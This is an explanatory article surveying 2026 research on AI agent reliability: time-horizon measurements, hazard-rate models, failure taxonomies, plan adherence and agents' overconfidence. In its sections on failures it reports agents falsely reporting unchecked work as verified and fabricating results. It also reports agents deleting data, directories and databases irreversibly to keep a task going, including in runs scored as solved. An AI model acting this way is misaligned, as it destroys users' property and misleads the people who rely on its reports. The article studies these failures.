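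In November 2026, METR published an update with longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The 16-hour warning concerned the earlier set of tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. GPT-6 Astra's 80% horizon would be around four hours if it were about a tenth of its 50% horizon, as with Opus 4.6.

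The rate of growth is much better established than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and for people's failed attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The horizons also depend on the choice of tasks. METR found that leaving out the tasks it had made public cut Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to about seven.

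### A half-life for agents

The 50% horizon is the easiest to measure, but few people would hand over their bookings at those odds. To estimate the horizon at 99%, one needs to know the shape of the whole curve. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a very simple one in 2025. Ord, in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, suggests that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, where a minute means the amount of work a person would do in that time. Statisticians call the chance of failing in the next moment, given no failure so far, the hazard rate. If it is constant, success falls by half over each further stretch of the same length, just as a radioactive sample decays:

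P(success) = 2^(−t/T₅₀)

This has the same form as pⁿ, but measures task length in minutes instead of steps. T₅₀ is the 50% horizon. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

The horizon for any other success rate *s* is T₅₀ × ln(s) / ln(0.5). The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon was 59 minutes in METR's original measurements, so its 80% horizon should have been about 19 minutes, reasonably close to the 15 that METR measured. The 99% horizon is about a seventieth of T₅₀, so an agent with a half-life of 10 hours (600 minutes) would have a 99% horizon of 600 × 0.0145 = 8.7 minutes.

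Ord noticed that METR's human professionals didn't fit a constant hazard rate. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which implied about 6% success at 12 hours, but the actual rate was above 20%. People might be better than agents at recovering from mistakes, but the human results also combined people of different ability, which could produce the same effect.

In February 2026 Ord changed position. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credits a reanalysis of METR's data by Gus Hamilton, who used a more flexible curve called the Weibull distribution. It adds one number, *k*, to the constant-hazard formula:

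P(success) = 2^(−(t/T₅₀)ᵏ)

If *k* is 1, the hazard is constant. If *k* is less than 1, the hazard falls as the task goes on, so an agent that has worked for an hour without failing is less likely to fail in the next minute than it was in the first minute. Hamilton found *k* below 1 for every model, typically around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. Ord was persuaded because *k* was clearly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone wouldn't have been enough, since a curve with an extra adjustable number always fits at least as well.

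With the Weibull curve, the horizon for success rate *s* is T₅₀ × (ln(s) / ln(0.5))^(1/k). For 99% success, with T₅₀ = 600 minutes and *k* = 0.6, the horizon is 600 × 0.0145^1.667, or about 0.52 minutes.

| Agent with a 10-hour half-life | Constant hazard | Declining hazard (*k* = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon | 3 hours 13 minutes | 1 hour 31 minutes |
| 90% horizon | 1 hour 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
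| 99% horizon | 8.7 minutes | 31 seconds |
| Success on a 20-hour task | 25% | 35% |
| Success on a 40-hour task | 6% | 20% |

A declining hazard raises the success rate on tasks longer than 10 hours but lowers it on shorter ones. Both curves pass through 50% at 10 hours, so an agent that fails less often late in a task must fail more often early on. This makes a declining hazard worse for someone who wants an agent to do short jobs dependably.

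Newer models have improved by lowering the hazard throughout the task, while *k* has barely changed. Ord expected Claude Opus 4.5 to have a value of *k* closer to that of humans, because its 50% horizon was excellent but its 80% horizon was only average, and he was puzzled when it didn't.

### Easy and hard tasks together

The data record whether an agent passed or failed tasks of different lengths, not when each failed run went wrong, so they can't show whether agents become more reliable as they work through a task. Only studies that examine runs step by step can find where failures begin. A curve with a declining hazard can appear even when the hazard is constant within every task.

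Ord had raised this possibility before Hamilton's analysis. Suppose half of all tasks are of an easy kind, on which an agent has a half-life of 40 hours, and the rest are of a hard kind, on which its half-life is one hour. Averaging the two gives the following success rates:

| Length of task | Easy kind | Hard kind | All tasks | Constant hazard with a 4-hour half-life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 98% | 50% | 74% | 84% |
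| 4 hours | 93% | 6% | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 76% | 0% | 38% | 6% |

The average success rate falls quickly at first, as the agent begins to fail the hard tasks, and then slowly, because nearly all the remaining successes are on easy ones. The "All tasks" column alone would therefore suggest that the hazard declines, although it never declines within an individual task.

METR's results suggest that an agent's reliability varies substantially between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of around 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had been a coin toss, six attempts would all have succeeded on only about one task in 64.

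Human time is also an imperfect guide to how hard a task is for a model. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for them than two-minute tasks. Under a constant hazard, by contrast, an agent with a one-hour half-life should succeed on 98% of two-minute tasks but only 71% of 30-minute ones. Fithian's finding implies that extending the horizon from three minutes to 30 was a much smaller achievement than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

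The differences are at least as large in ordinary work. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI studied how its own researchers use coding agents. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents completed on their own 46% of research tasks of two to four hours. They succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed on 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models).

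Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such work is much messier than METR's tasks and that extrapolations from METR's chart badly overstate what agents can do. Naam puts the extrapolated 80% horizon in September 2026 at 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, which is therefore about 12 minutes. The size of the gap is doubtful because METR did not measure the 26.7 hours, which came from converting scores on a general index of ability into METR's units. METR accepts that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work and that agents do worse on messy tasks.

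Together, OpenAI's figures are hard to reconcile with a single constant hazard. Under a constant hazard, an agent with an 80% horizon of 12 minutes would complete only 3 or 4% of three-hour tasks, but OpenAI reports 46%. The two figures may not cover the same models and tasks, but that is unlikely to explain a tenfold difference. Agents must find many short tasks hard and many long ones fairly easy.

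For a company, the kind of task may therefore matter more than its length. In the invented example above, the agent's 99% horizon is about 35 minutes on easy tasks and 52 seconds on hard ones. The horizon for both kinds together is a little under two minutes, which is far too short for the easy tasks and too long for the hard ones.

### Why nobody knows the 99% horizon

METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and the result would depend heavily on faults in the tasks. For example, if the grading software wrongly fails one correct answer in a hundred, a perfect agent scores 99%.

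The alternative is to extend a curve that fits the existing results, but several curves fit about equally well and give different 99% horizons. METR's own curve fits slightly better than the Weibull, as Ord reports, but its 99% horizon is about 20 times as long. For an agent with a 10-hour half-life, that would be roughly ten minutes instead of 31 seconds. Ord leans slightly towards the Weibull because it seems more plausible before looking at the data, but concludes that horizons at this level are "deeply uncertain".

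The few failures on very short tasks have a large influence on these curves. METR recalculated the curve for Opus 4.6 as if the model had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this change could only improve the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while its 80% horizon almost doubled. The handful of failures on easy tasks had made the original curve too shallow everywhere else.

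METR also tried a curve that assumes a 0.5% chance of failure on even the most trivial task, partly because research on human reliability has found similar rates. If that assumption is right, the agent has no 99.9% horizon, because no task is short enough. The Weibull curve gives the agent with a 10-hour half-life a 99.9% horizon of two-thirds of a second, but hardly any useful task is that short. Here the curves extend beyond anything METR has tested.

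Horizons at 50% and 80% success have grown at about the same rate, and METR expects those at higher success rates to do the same. If so, the difference between 31 seconds and 8.7 minutes is about four doublings, or 15 months of progress at the latest reported rate. A gap of that size matters to a company deciding whether to use an agent this year, but much less to a forecast for the next decade.

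A company can also test an agent on its own tasks instead of relying on the curves. Showing 99% success takes about 300 runs without a failure, and showing 99.9% takes ten times as many. The work in those 300 runs would take a person 25 hours if each task takes five minutes, or 3,000 hours if each takes ten hours. Someone also has to check that every result is right.

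## Where agent failures begin and how they spread

A pass rate doesn't show whether a failed run went wrong at its second step or its fiftieth. Finding out requires reading the trajectory, the full record of the agent's thoughts, actions and results. Several groups of researchers did this in 2026, some with human readers and some with language models. They describe much the same mistakes but disagree about which ones cause the rest.

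### Mistakes in the order of a run

An agent can go wrong at the outset by misreading the goal and working towards something the user didn't ask for. Wang and colleagues found this in teams where one agent acts as manager and recruits others. In ten runs, the manager gave its team a garbled version of the task or a different task, so the agents that answered never received the real question.

An agent may also have the right goal but lose track of a constraint, a condition the result has to meet. *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) describes a run that needed information for a particular date. The web-browsing agent failed to get that information at nine separate steps.

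An invented fact is information that the agent relies on but no user, document or tool supplied. In another run from *AgentRx*, an agent downloaded a PDF to one location and then tried to open a file called "path_to_july_2020_paper.pdf", which didn't exist.

Sometimes an agent chooses a reasonable kind of action but picks the wrong tool or target. One agent, for example, had to ask Alex Turner a question but sent it to somebody else. An agent can also act correctly and then misread the result. A shopping assistant told a customer that there were 11 T-shirt options, which didn't match the product details it had just retrieved.

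An agent departs from its plan when it skips, reorders or adds steps without good reason. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, give the example of a coding agent told to read the code, reproduce the bug, fix it and test the fix. The agent read the code, made a change and submitted it, and the bug remained.

Repetition means trying the same thing again with no reason to expect a different result. In the run with the missing date, the agent in charge turned to email to get the information and returned to that strategy at least seven times, though the annotators thought it a poor one. But repetition isn't always a mistake. Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, found it in over 90% of successful runs by the model Kimi-K2 on IT incidents, where engineers often confirm a repair by checking the same measurement twice.

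The last two kinds of mistake come at the end of a run. In a premature stop, the agent quits before the work is done, as Kimi-K2 often did just before solving an incident. In a false report of success, the agent presents unfinished or unchecked work as done. In one of Wang and colleagues' runs, an agent that was supposed to check the distances to some gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

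### A map of 6,967 mistakes

Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed count in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*. They collected 2,518 runs, of which 1,851 were tasks in a computer terminal, 565 repairs to real software and 102 analyses of biological data. The terminal and software runs used models from 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.

A step counted as a mistake if it committed the agent to something, was wrong on the evidence available at the time, and took the task off course. Two people independently looked for the first mistake in each run. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then sorted all 6,967 mistakes in the software and terminal runs by type and judged whether each was new or resulted from an earlier one.

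| Kind of mistake | Share of all mistakes | Share of that kind that were fresh |
|---|---|---|
| Actions, such as invalid or repeated commands | 45.1% | 35% |
| Planning | 24.0% | 46% |
| Reasoning, such as false assumptions | 10.8% | 69% |
| Tools and environment, such as missing software | 6.9% | 75% |
| Failing to adapt or judge progress | 4.3% | 19% |
| Ending the run | 2.7% | 62% |
| Testing the work | 2.6% | 43% |
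| Reading results | 1.5% | 51% |
| Memory | 1.2% | 74% |
| Form or content of the answer | 0.9% | 68% |

Faulty actions are the most common mistakes, but about two-thirds of them result from an earlier mistake. For example, an agent that wrongly assumes a program is installed may produce a string of commands that the computer rejects. When Rahman and colleagues looked only at the first mistake in each run, they found that 46% were reasoning or planning faults and 24% were faulty actions. They conclude that reasoning and planning faults start most failures and that faulty actions are mostly symptoms.

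The table suggests a more moderate conclusion, that an agent with perfect plans would still make many fresh mistakes while carrying them out. Faulty actions are so numerous that the fresh ones alone come to about 1,100, or about 35% of all fresh mistakes. Planning accounts for about 770 fresh mistakes and reasoning for about 520, which together make up about 41%.

After a first mistake, agents solved the task in only 30.5% of runs. In 38.5%, the agent never acknowledged the mistake in its later reasoning. Agents that noticed a mistake usually did so because of an error message. They caught a mistake without one in only about one run in seven.

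These averages combine kinds of work with very different results. In software repair, agents overlooked 76% of their first mistakes but still solved about three-quarters of the tasks, because a failing test can expose a mistake that the agent's reasoning missed. In terminal tasks, they usually noticed the mistake but solved fewer than one task in five. Within each kind of work, agents that noticed a mistake recovered hardly more often than agents that didn't. The 30.5% therefore depends heavily on the mix of tasks, and including more software repairs would have raised it. Rahman and colleagues treat the recovery results as indicative only.

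The annotators found no single decisive mistake in about 43% of failed runs, so the idea of a first mistake doesn't fit every run either. Some of the mistakes in successful runs may have been fairly harmless, which would make agents look better at recovering than they are.

Mistakes tend to cluster. After a correct step, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time in software repair and 5.3% of the time in terminal tasks. After a wrong step, these rates rose to 40.4% and 58.1%. This contradicts the formula pⁿ, which assumes that steps are independent.

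But it doesn't prove that one mistake causes the next. Suppose that nine runs in ten contain no mistakes, and that the tenth is so hard that each step has an independent 50% chance of being wrong. Every wrong step then comes from the hard run, so the step after it is wrong 50% of the time, compared with only 2.6% for the step after a correct one. Mistakes cluster even more in this example than in the real data, although none of them influences another.

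The judgments about which mistakes were fresh are better evidence that errors spread. The share of mistakes judged fresh fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last third, as agents built on their earlier mistakes. Self-conditioning, in which a model's earlier errors make new ones more likely, may also contribute to the spread.

### Damage in successful runs

Some agents did harm in runs that the test scored as solved. In one, an agent ran out of disk space while building a project, deleted the largest directory it could find and finished the job. The directory held the only copy of a long-running experiment. In another, the agent made up a result instead of computing it.

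Rahman and colleagues searched all the runs for unsafe actions and found 65, most of which overwrote files, deleted data or destroyed databases. None was necessary for the task, and three-quarters were irreversible. The agent acknowledged no risk in 97% of cases. Many of the actions came late in long runs, when the agent was short of space and cleared files to keep going.

Between 3 and 14 of the solved runs included an irreversible, destructive action, depending on which language model judged them. The study's totals imply about 1,150 solved runs, so the rate is roughly between one in 400 and one in 80. That is low, but the deletion of Replit's production database shows how much damage one such action can do.

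The human annotators had labelled over half of the unsafe steps as correct. They were judging whether a step moved the task forward, and an unsafe step, such as deleting a directory to free up space, can do that. Safety evaluations therefore need to check for harm separately from task errors. Fabricated results turned up mostly in open-ended, science-style tasks, where no automatic check could expose them.

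### Early faults and unused evidence

Wang and colleagues traced failures to the earliest fault whose effects lasted until the end of the run. They studied 95 failed runs, nearly all from teams of agents answering questions using web pages, files and code. Claude, a language model, annotated the runs, and the paper doesn't test whether people following the same instructions would agree with it. This is a serious limitation because when Rahman and colleagues asked six models to find the first mistake in a run, even the best found it in fewer than a third of the software and terminal runs.

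The fault typically entered early, at a median of 18% of the way through the run (for example, step 9 of 50). The failure became visible a median of 67% of the run later. Wrong decisions based on adequate information accounted for 42% of the faults, invented facts for 26%, and misread or dropped results for 11%.

In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed. Agents acted on this evidence in only seven of those 68 runs. In 41, an agent had the evidence in its input but never mentioned it, and in 19, an agent acknowledged it and carried on, as with the gyms.

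Noticing a problem didn't help much here either. In 29 runs, agents or tools flagged a problem, but no response fully removed the error. Typically, the agent in charge noticed that the team was stuck in a loop and changed the next action, but it kept the false assumption behind the loop, so the loop returned in another form.

The 72% comes from a sample of only failed runs, so it excludes runs in which an agent used contrary evidence to correct itself and then succeeded. The study therefore shows that evidence often goes unused when agents fail, but not how often agents use it overall. The annotator also had hindsight, and a contradiction is easier to find in a finished record than during the run.

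The run in which an agent renamed its own account isn't one of the 95, but it shows how an early fault can affect the rest of a run. Only two of the agent's 98 actions, renaming the account and sending the message, changed anything outside the agent. Wang and colleagues trace the failure to the agent's decision to rename an account instead of searching the staff directory for Alex Turner.

After the message went to the wrong person, the agent's record falsely showed that it had asked Alex. Waiting for Alex's reply would have been sensible if that were true, so each of the 81 turns of waiting was consistent with the one before. The chat had twice displayed evidence that something was wrong, but nothing in the run prompted the agent to check.

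Failures begin later in some kinds of work than in others. In a selection of Rahman and colleagues' runs, failed terminal tasks had a median of 24 steps, and the first mistake came at a median of step 7. Failed software repairs were about as long, with a median of 23 steps, but the first mistake came at step 14. These results differ from Wang and colleagues' figure partly because the two groups use different definitions. Rahman and colleagues don't count passive reading as a possible mistake, and a software repair begins with a lot of reading. Wang and colleagues date a fault from when a false statement enters the plan or the notes, even if the agent doesn't act on it until much later.

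### Whether agents follow their plans

A good plan helps little if the agent abandons it. Liu and colleagues examined 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a harness for repairing software, with four language models. The standard plan was to read the code, reproduce the bug, fix it and test the fix. The researchers also removed the plan, left out or added phases, changed their order, or repeated the plan during the run.

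They scored how closely each run followed its plan by combining three numbers between 0 and 1:

compliance = (phases covered × phases in order × freedom from extra phases)^(1/3)

The agent that only read the code and changed it scores 0.5 for covering two of the four phases, 0.5 for having two of the four in the right order, and 1 for adding no extra phases. Its compliance is (0.5 × 0.5 × 1)^(1/3), or about 0.63. An agent can therefore get a moderate score without doing any testing.

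Without a plan, the models followed patterns learned in training and solved fewer problems. Devstral-small, a model specialised in coding, still went through most of the standard phases, while the two DeepSeek models mostly read and changed the code.

Overall, agents did worse with a plan that left out a phase than with no plan. GPT-5 mini, for example, did much worse when the plan left out testing, because it submitted faulty repairs that it would otherwise have caught. Some of the decline came from formatting errors. When the plan left out reproducing the bug, DeepSeek-R1 wrote its tool requests in the wrong format on 349 problems, and the harness eventually ended such runs. Its results there show how fragile the model was with that harness and are only weak evidence about the effect of a poor plan.

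Reminding the agent of the standard plan every five steps raised the success rate of all four models. This result supports Liu and colleagues' suspicion that a plan loses influence as error messages and file contents fill the model's input. However, measured compliance with the plan rose only for DeepSeek-V3, so the reminders may have helped the other models mainly by keeping them on the task.

Following the plan closely didn't guarantee success. Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1 followed it more closely in successful runs. GPT-5 mini followed it slightly more closely in failed runs, though the difference could easily be chance. It tended to skip reproducing the bug on easy problems and follow the whole plan on hard ones, which it was more likely to fail anyway.

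The standard plan also caused some failures. Each model solved a few problems only when it had no plan. On those problems, a model with the plan wrote a faulty test to reproduce the bug and then spent the run trying to pass it.

In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had models write their own plans and then act in an ordinary agent loop. Agents carried out every declared step in order in 12% to 68% of runs, depending on the model and the test. They followed longer plans much less often. On ALFWorld, a test of household tasks in a simulated home, the model Gemma-4-26B kept to about half of its plans with four or five steps but only 5% of those with six or seven. Some departures were probably sensible responses to what the agent found, so the share of runs that departed from the plan is not an error rate.

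When the software enforced the structure of the plan, success rose from 48% to 92% on ALFWorld and from 36% to 44% on a test of software repair. The ALFWorld gain probably overstates the value of sticking to a plan, because the best-performing method there carried out several plans and kept the most promising result.

### Faults in the plan itself

*Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is designed to test planning separately from execution. It has 4,209 cases in 22 subject areas. In some, the model writes a complete plan, including every tool request, before any of it is carried out. In others, the model receives the record of a partly finished run and chooses the next one to three steps. A language model judges the answers and marks up to six kinds of error.

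GPT-5 produced a correct complete plan 74.5% of the time, the best result among 12 models from 2024 and 2025. It chose correct next steps 77.4% of the time, but its errors on the two tasks were quite different:

| Error by GPT-5 | Complete plans | Next steps |
|---|---|---|
| Misread the goal | 0.3% | 3.9% |
| Left work out or stopped early | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| Broke a constraint | 16.4% | 5.9% |
| Faulty logic | 6.3% | 16.3% |
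| Misused a tool | 2.3% | 8.2% |
| Invented a fact | 3.8% | 0.0% |

When GPT-5 planned everything in advance, it almost always had the right goal but often broke a stated condition. A booking agent like this would seldom plan a trip to the wrong city but might well exceed the budget. When GPT-5 chose only the next steps, it had fewer conditions to track, and faulty logic became the main problem.

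When Sun and colleagues gave GPT-5 two to ten extra tools that were irrelevant but resembled the useful ones, the accuracy of its complete plans fell from 77.3% to 55.4%, while its accuracy in choosing next steps fell by only 6.7 percentage points. A company that connects its agent to every system it owns may therefore get worse plans, especially if the agent plans far ahead.

When a tool failed, GPT-5 switched to a suitable substitute in 76% of cases, while GPT-4o did so in only 42% and more often did something else.

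### Why the taxonomies disagree

Barke and colleagues looked for a single root cause in each of 170 failed runs. They define it as the first failure from which the agent never recovered. The cause varied greatly with the type of work:

| Root cause | Retail customer service | Cloud incidents | Web and file tasks | Runs from earlier collections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misread a tool's output | 20.5% | 33.3% | 34.1% | 33.3% |
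| Departed from instructions or plan | 20.5% | 23.8% | 18.2% | 33.3% |
| Lacked information from the user | 33.3% | 19.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Invented information | 2.6% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 17.8% |
| Made the wrong plan for the goal | 15.4% | 0% | 9.1% | 6.7% |
| Met a safety or access block | 0% | 0% | 20.5% | 2.2% |
| Met a system failure | 2.6% | 14.3% | 2.3% | 0% |
| Had no tool for the request | 5.1% | 0% | 6.8% | 2.2% |
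| Made an invalid tool request | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.2% |

An invalid tool request was the root cause of only one failure in 170, although invalid commands were among the most common mistakes in Rahman and colleagues' count. Both can be true because a rejected command usually produces an error message that helps the agent correct it, while a misread result produces no such message. Invalid commands are therefore frequent but rarely cause the agent to fail.

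The best-known scheme for classifying agent failures is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy. It sorts 14 kinds of failure into three groups: system design, misalignment between agents, and checking of the work. A single run can have several kinds of failure. Sebin and colleagues, who include some of MAST's creators, applied it to 310 runs on IT incidents. Failed runs by Gemini 3 Flash averaged 2.6 kinds of failure, compared with 5.3 for the weaker GPT-OSS-120B.

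MAST describes symptoms, so it is less useful for finding causes. Wang and colleagues gave the MAST label "incorrect verification" to 44 of their runs and found five origins behind it. The original fault was a wrong decision in 16 runs and an invented fact in another 16. The rest began with a garbled handover between agents, a misread result or a defective brief. A developer who knew only the label wouldn't know which of these to fix. Sebin and colleagues are inconsistent about how serious incorrect verification is, listing it first as a fatal flaw and later as one that agents can recover from.

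Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026) propose another scheme in *Diagnosing with Insights*, with ten kinds of failure in reasoning, control of the run and action. They argue for looking for the failure that best explains the outcome rather than the first mistake, because a capable agent may repair that mistake.

| Scheme | Kinds of failure | What gets a label |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 88, in ten families | Every mistake |
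| MAST | 14, in three groups | Every symptom |
| Sun and colleagues | 6 | Every error in a plan |
| Wang and colleagues | 7 | The earliest fault that contributed to the failure |
| Barke and colleagues | 9 | The first failure without recovery |
| Bi and colleagues | 10, in three groups | The failure that best explains the outcome |

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) groups the findings of 27 papers into six broad clusters, one of which is problems with measurement.

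Different definitions of the root cause can place it many steps apart in the same run. Who&When, a public collection of failed runs, includes the run with the non-existent PDF path. Its human annotators placed the decisive mistake at step 3, where the web-browsing agent couldn't access the documents. Barke and colleagues point out that the team of agents recovered by switching to an agent that handles files, and instead put the root cause at step 33, where that agent tried to open the invented path.

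The failure origins Wang and colleagues identified exactly matched Who&When's human labels in 40 of 88 runs. They were earlier than the labels in 37 runs, usually because the plan already contained a false assumption before an agent acted on it, and later in 11.

Even under one definition, annotators don't always agree. Researchers usually measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by luck:

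κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two people would agree half the time by chance but agree 85% of the time, κ is 0.35 / 0.5, or 0.7. Two studies found good agreement between human annotators, given how difficult the judgment is. Rahman and colleagues' annotators reached 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on which step contained the first one. Barke and colleagues' annotators reached 0.89, though on only 30 runs.

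Two language models agreed much less on the exact type of a mistake (0.30) than on which of the ten families it belonged to (0.66) or whether it was fresh (0.64). Rahman and colleagues therefore don't base conclusions on exact types, and claims that one narrow kind of mistake is the most common deserve little weight.

All these schemes can also miss a failure of the surrounding software. Wang and colleagues searched the text of Who&When and found that 26 of its 58 runs by hand-built teams had ended when a content filter blocked a request from the agent in charge. In 25 of these, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. Human annotators blamed a different agent in 21 of those 25 runs. Anyone can repeat the search, so this finding doesn't depend on Claude's annotation.

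### Planning or execution

Each study draws the line between planning and execution in a different place, so these counts don't settle which of the two causes most agent failures. Rahman and colleagues attribute 46% of first mistakes to reasoning and planning, but that category includes ignoring information the agent had already gathered, which is an execution failure if execution includes keeping track of the state. Barke and colleagues found that the agent had formed the wrong plan in only about 8% of runs, but had misread a result or departed from its instructions in 55%. In Wang and colleagues' study, wrong decisions were the largest category, yet more faults arose while agents were carrying out steps than while they were deliberating.

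Experiments that change one thing at a time are more informative. Sun and colleagues had three models write plans, revise them in response to criticism from Gemini 3 Pro, and carry out both versions. On a customer service test called τ²-bench, revision raised the share of GPT-4o's plans that a judge considered correct from 35% to 65.5%, but the average score for the finished tasks rose only from 0.56 to 0.63. The other two models' plans also improved greatly, while their average scores rose by only 0.03 and 0.07.

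Better plans therefore help, but most of the improvement seems to be lost before the end of the task. Part of the gap may come from the judging, because a plan revised to address one model's criticisms could score well with a similar judge without being much better. GPT-4o scored 0.56 even though only 35% of its plans were judged correct, so either it corrected many of its plans during the task or the judge was too strict.

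The reminders in Liu and colleagues' study changed only what happened during execution. They added nothing to the plan, and success still rose.

In Barke and colleagues' cloud incidents, the agents followed an existing troubleshooting guide, so these cases come closest to showing what happens when agents don't have to plan for themselves. None of the 42 failures came from a wrong plan. In 24 of them, the agent misread a result or departed from its instructions.

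## Whether agents and their users can spot a bad plan

A bad plan does little harm if somebody notices it before the agent acts on it. When people plan badly, their writing often shows it. A trainee who doesn't understand airline fares tends to write a hesitant or muddled plan, so a supervisor looks more closely. A language model writes just as clearly when it gets the fares wrong as when it gets them right. For the Oslo trip, a plan can look just as tidy when it puts payment before the baggage check.

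A reader who mistakes fluency for understanding will approve a fluent but flawed plan without checking it. Asking the model to explain the plan doesn't help much, because Mancoridis and colleagues found that models can state a rule correctly and then break it. The mistake will be caught only if the agent or the user doubts the agent's work.

### Agents judging their own work

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether coding agents can predict their own success. Three models attempted 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a test in which a typical task requires changes to several files. A second copy of the same model estimated the chance of success from only the task and existing code before the run, from the agent's progress so far during it, and from the finished change afterwards. One version of the final estimate used a prompt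 with an instruction to look for bugs first.

| | Actual success | Estimate before | Three-quarters through | Afterwards | Afterwards, looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 70% | 47% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 67% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 17% | 61% | 47% |

Almost every average estimate was far too high, which a company could correct by subtracting a fixed amount. But the estimates also did little to separate good work from bad. For finished changes, their discrimination score was between 0.51 and 0.58, where 0.5 is chance.

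Estimates made before the work began were slightly better at this for all three models (0.53 to 0.64), even though they used less information. With only 100 tasks, the difference could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible code raises the confidence of a model that reads it. One task was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. The copy that had seen only the task gave a 45% chance of success, because the agent would have to find the exact internal name of the setting. The copy that read the finished code gave 82% because the logic seemed sound, but the change failed.

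Drops in confidence during a run were no more useful. Confidence fell over the course of 97% of Claude's runs and 71% of GPT's, but it fell by similar amounts in successful and failed runs. Stopping an agent whenever its confidence dropped would therefore also have ended runs that would have succeeded.

Reviewers of finished work were best calibrated when they looked for bugs, which cut their average overestimate by 13 to 15 percentage points. In one case, an agent had added a book identifier to the list of fields that a library's search retrieves. The ordinary reviewer gave the change an 85% chance of being correct. The reviewer looking for bugs rightly doubted it, giving it 25% after noticing that another function would still leave the identifier out of the reply.

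For GPT-5.2 Codex, though, the instruction lowered estimates by almost the same amount for good and bad changes, so subtracting a fixed amount from every estimate would have worked at least as well. For Gemini and Claude, it lowered estimates more for bad changes, which is what a user needs, but again the sample was too small to rule out chance. The extra scrutiny also raised the cost of each review from $0.23 to $0.52.

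The reviewers could read the code but not run it. Coding agents can usually also run tests, so the results apply more to work that an agent can only reread, such as an itinerary or a contract, than to coding.

Models may also favour their own work. Epoch AI, a research group, reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) that models preferred their own output to better work by people. On 25 tasks, however, Kaddour and colleagues found that GPT and Gemini both rated GPT's changes higher. GPT gave its own changes an average 74% chance of success and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave GPT's changes 91% and its own 72%. GPT did succeed more often across the full 100 tasks. Favouritism can't explain the overconfidence, since the models also overrated each other's work.

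### A poor plan that agents didn't question

*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, October 2026) reports that agents overestimate their results in scientific work too. The agents had to choose and run published specialist models for tasks in astrophysics and genomics. In some runs they also had to predict their own score, and on average their predictions were too high.

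The size of the error depended on the model and the instructions. The smallest of the three main models was the most overconfident. A full recipe for the task sharply reduced the error, which suggests that users can reduce overconfidence by giving better instructions. Claude Sonnet 5 was better calibrated than the largest of the three models, which fits the Princeton group's finding that calibration has improved in newer models.

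One task shows how easily agents can follow a reasonable-looking plan without challenging it. They had to answer 152 multiple-choice questions about astronomy and could use AstroSage, a language model specialised in the subject. AstroSage scores 67%, while the agents' own models averaged 97% when answering directly, so the right plan was to ignore AstroSage. The agents used it in 99.8% of runs and averaged 69%.

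A person asked to approve the plan would probably have agreed, because using an astronomy model for astronomy questions sounds sensible. Wiedmann and colleagues suggest that the agents assumed a specialist would be better, or explored too little. The set-up may have encouraged the mistake, since an agent that finds a collection of specialist models may take it as a hint to use them. But even a tool that scored the agents' answers on request barely improved results on this task.

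The researchers also tried telling agents to check their work. The strongest instruction told them not to submit an answer unless their own check was convincing. In the two models whose behaviour the researchers analysed, the share of runs in which the agent compared its answer with reference data rose only from 19% to 22%. In about three-quarters of runs, the agent checked only the format. Such an agent can truthfully report that it has checked its answer, and a user may assume the check was much more thorough than it was.

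A format check would also have missed most of the bad answers in a task where agents estimated each galaxy's redshift, a measure of how much its light has stretched on the way to Earth. In more than half of the completed runs, the agents' estimates were little or no better than giving every galaxy the average value.

### Agreement between repeated runs

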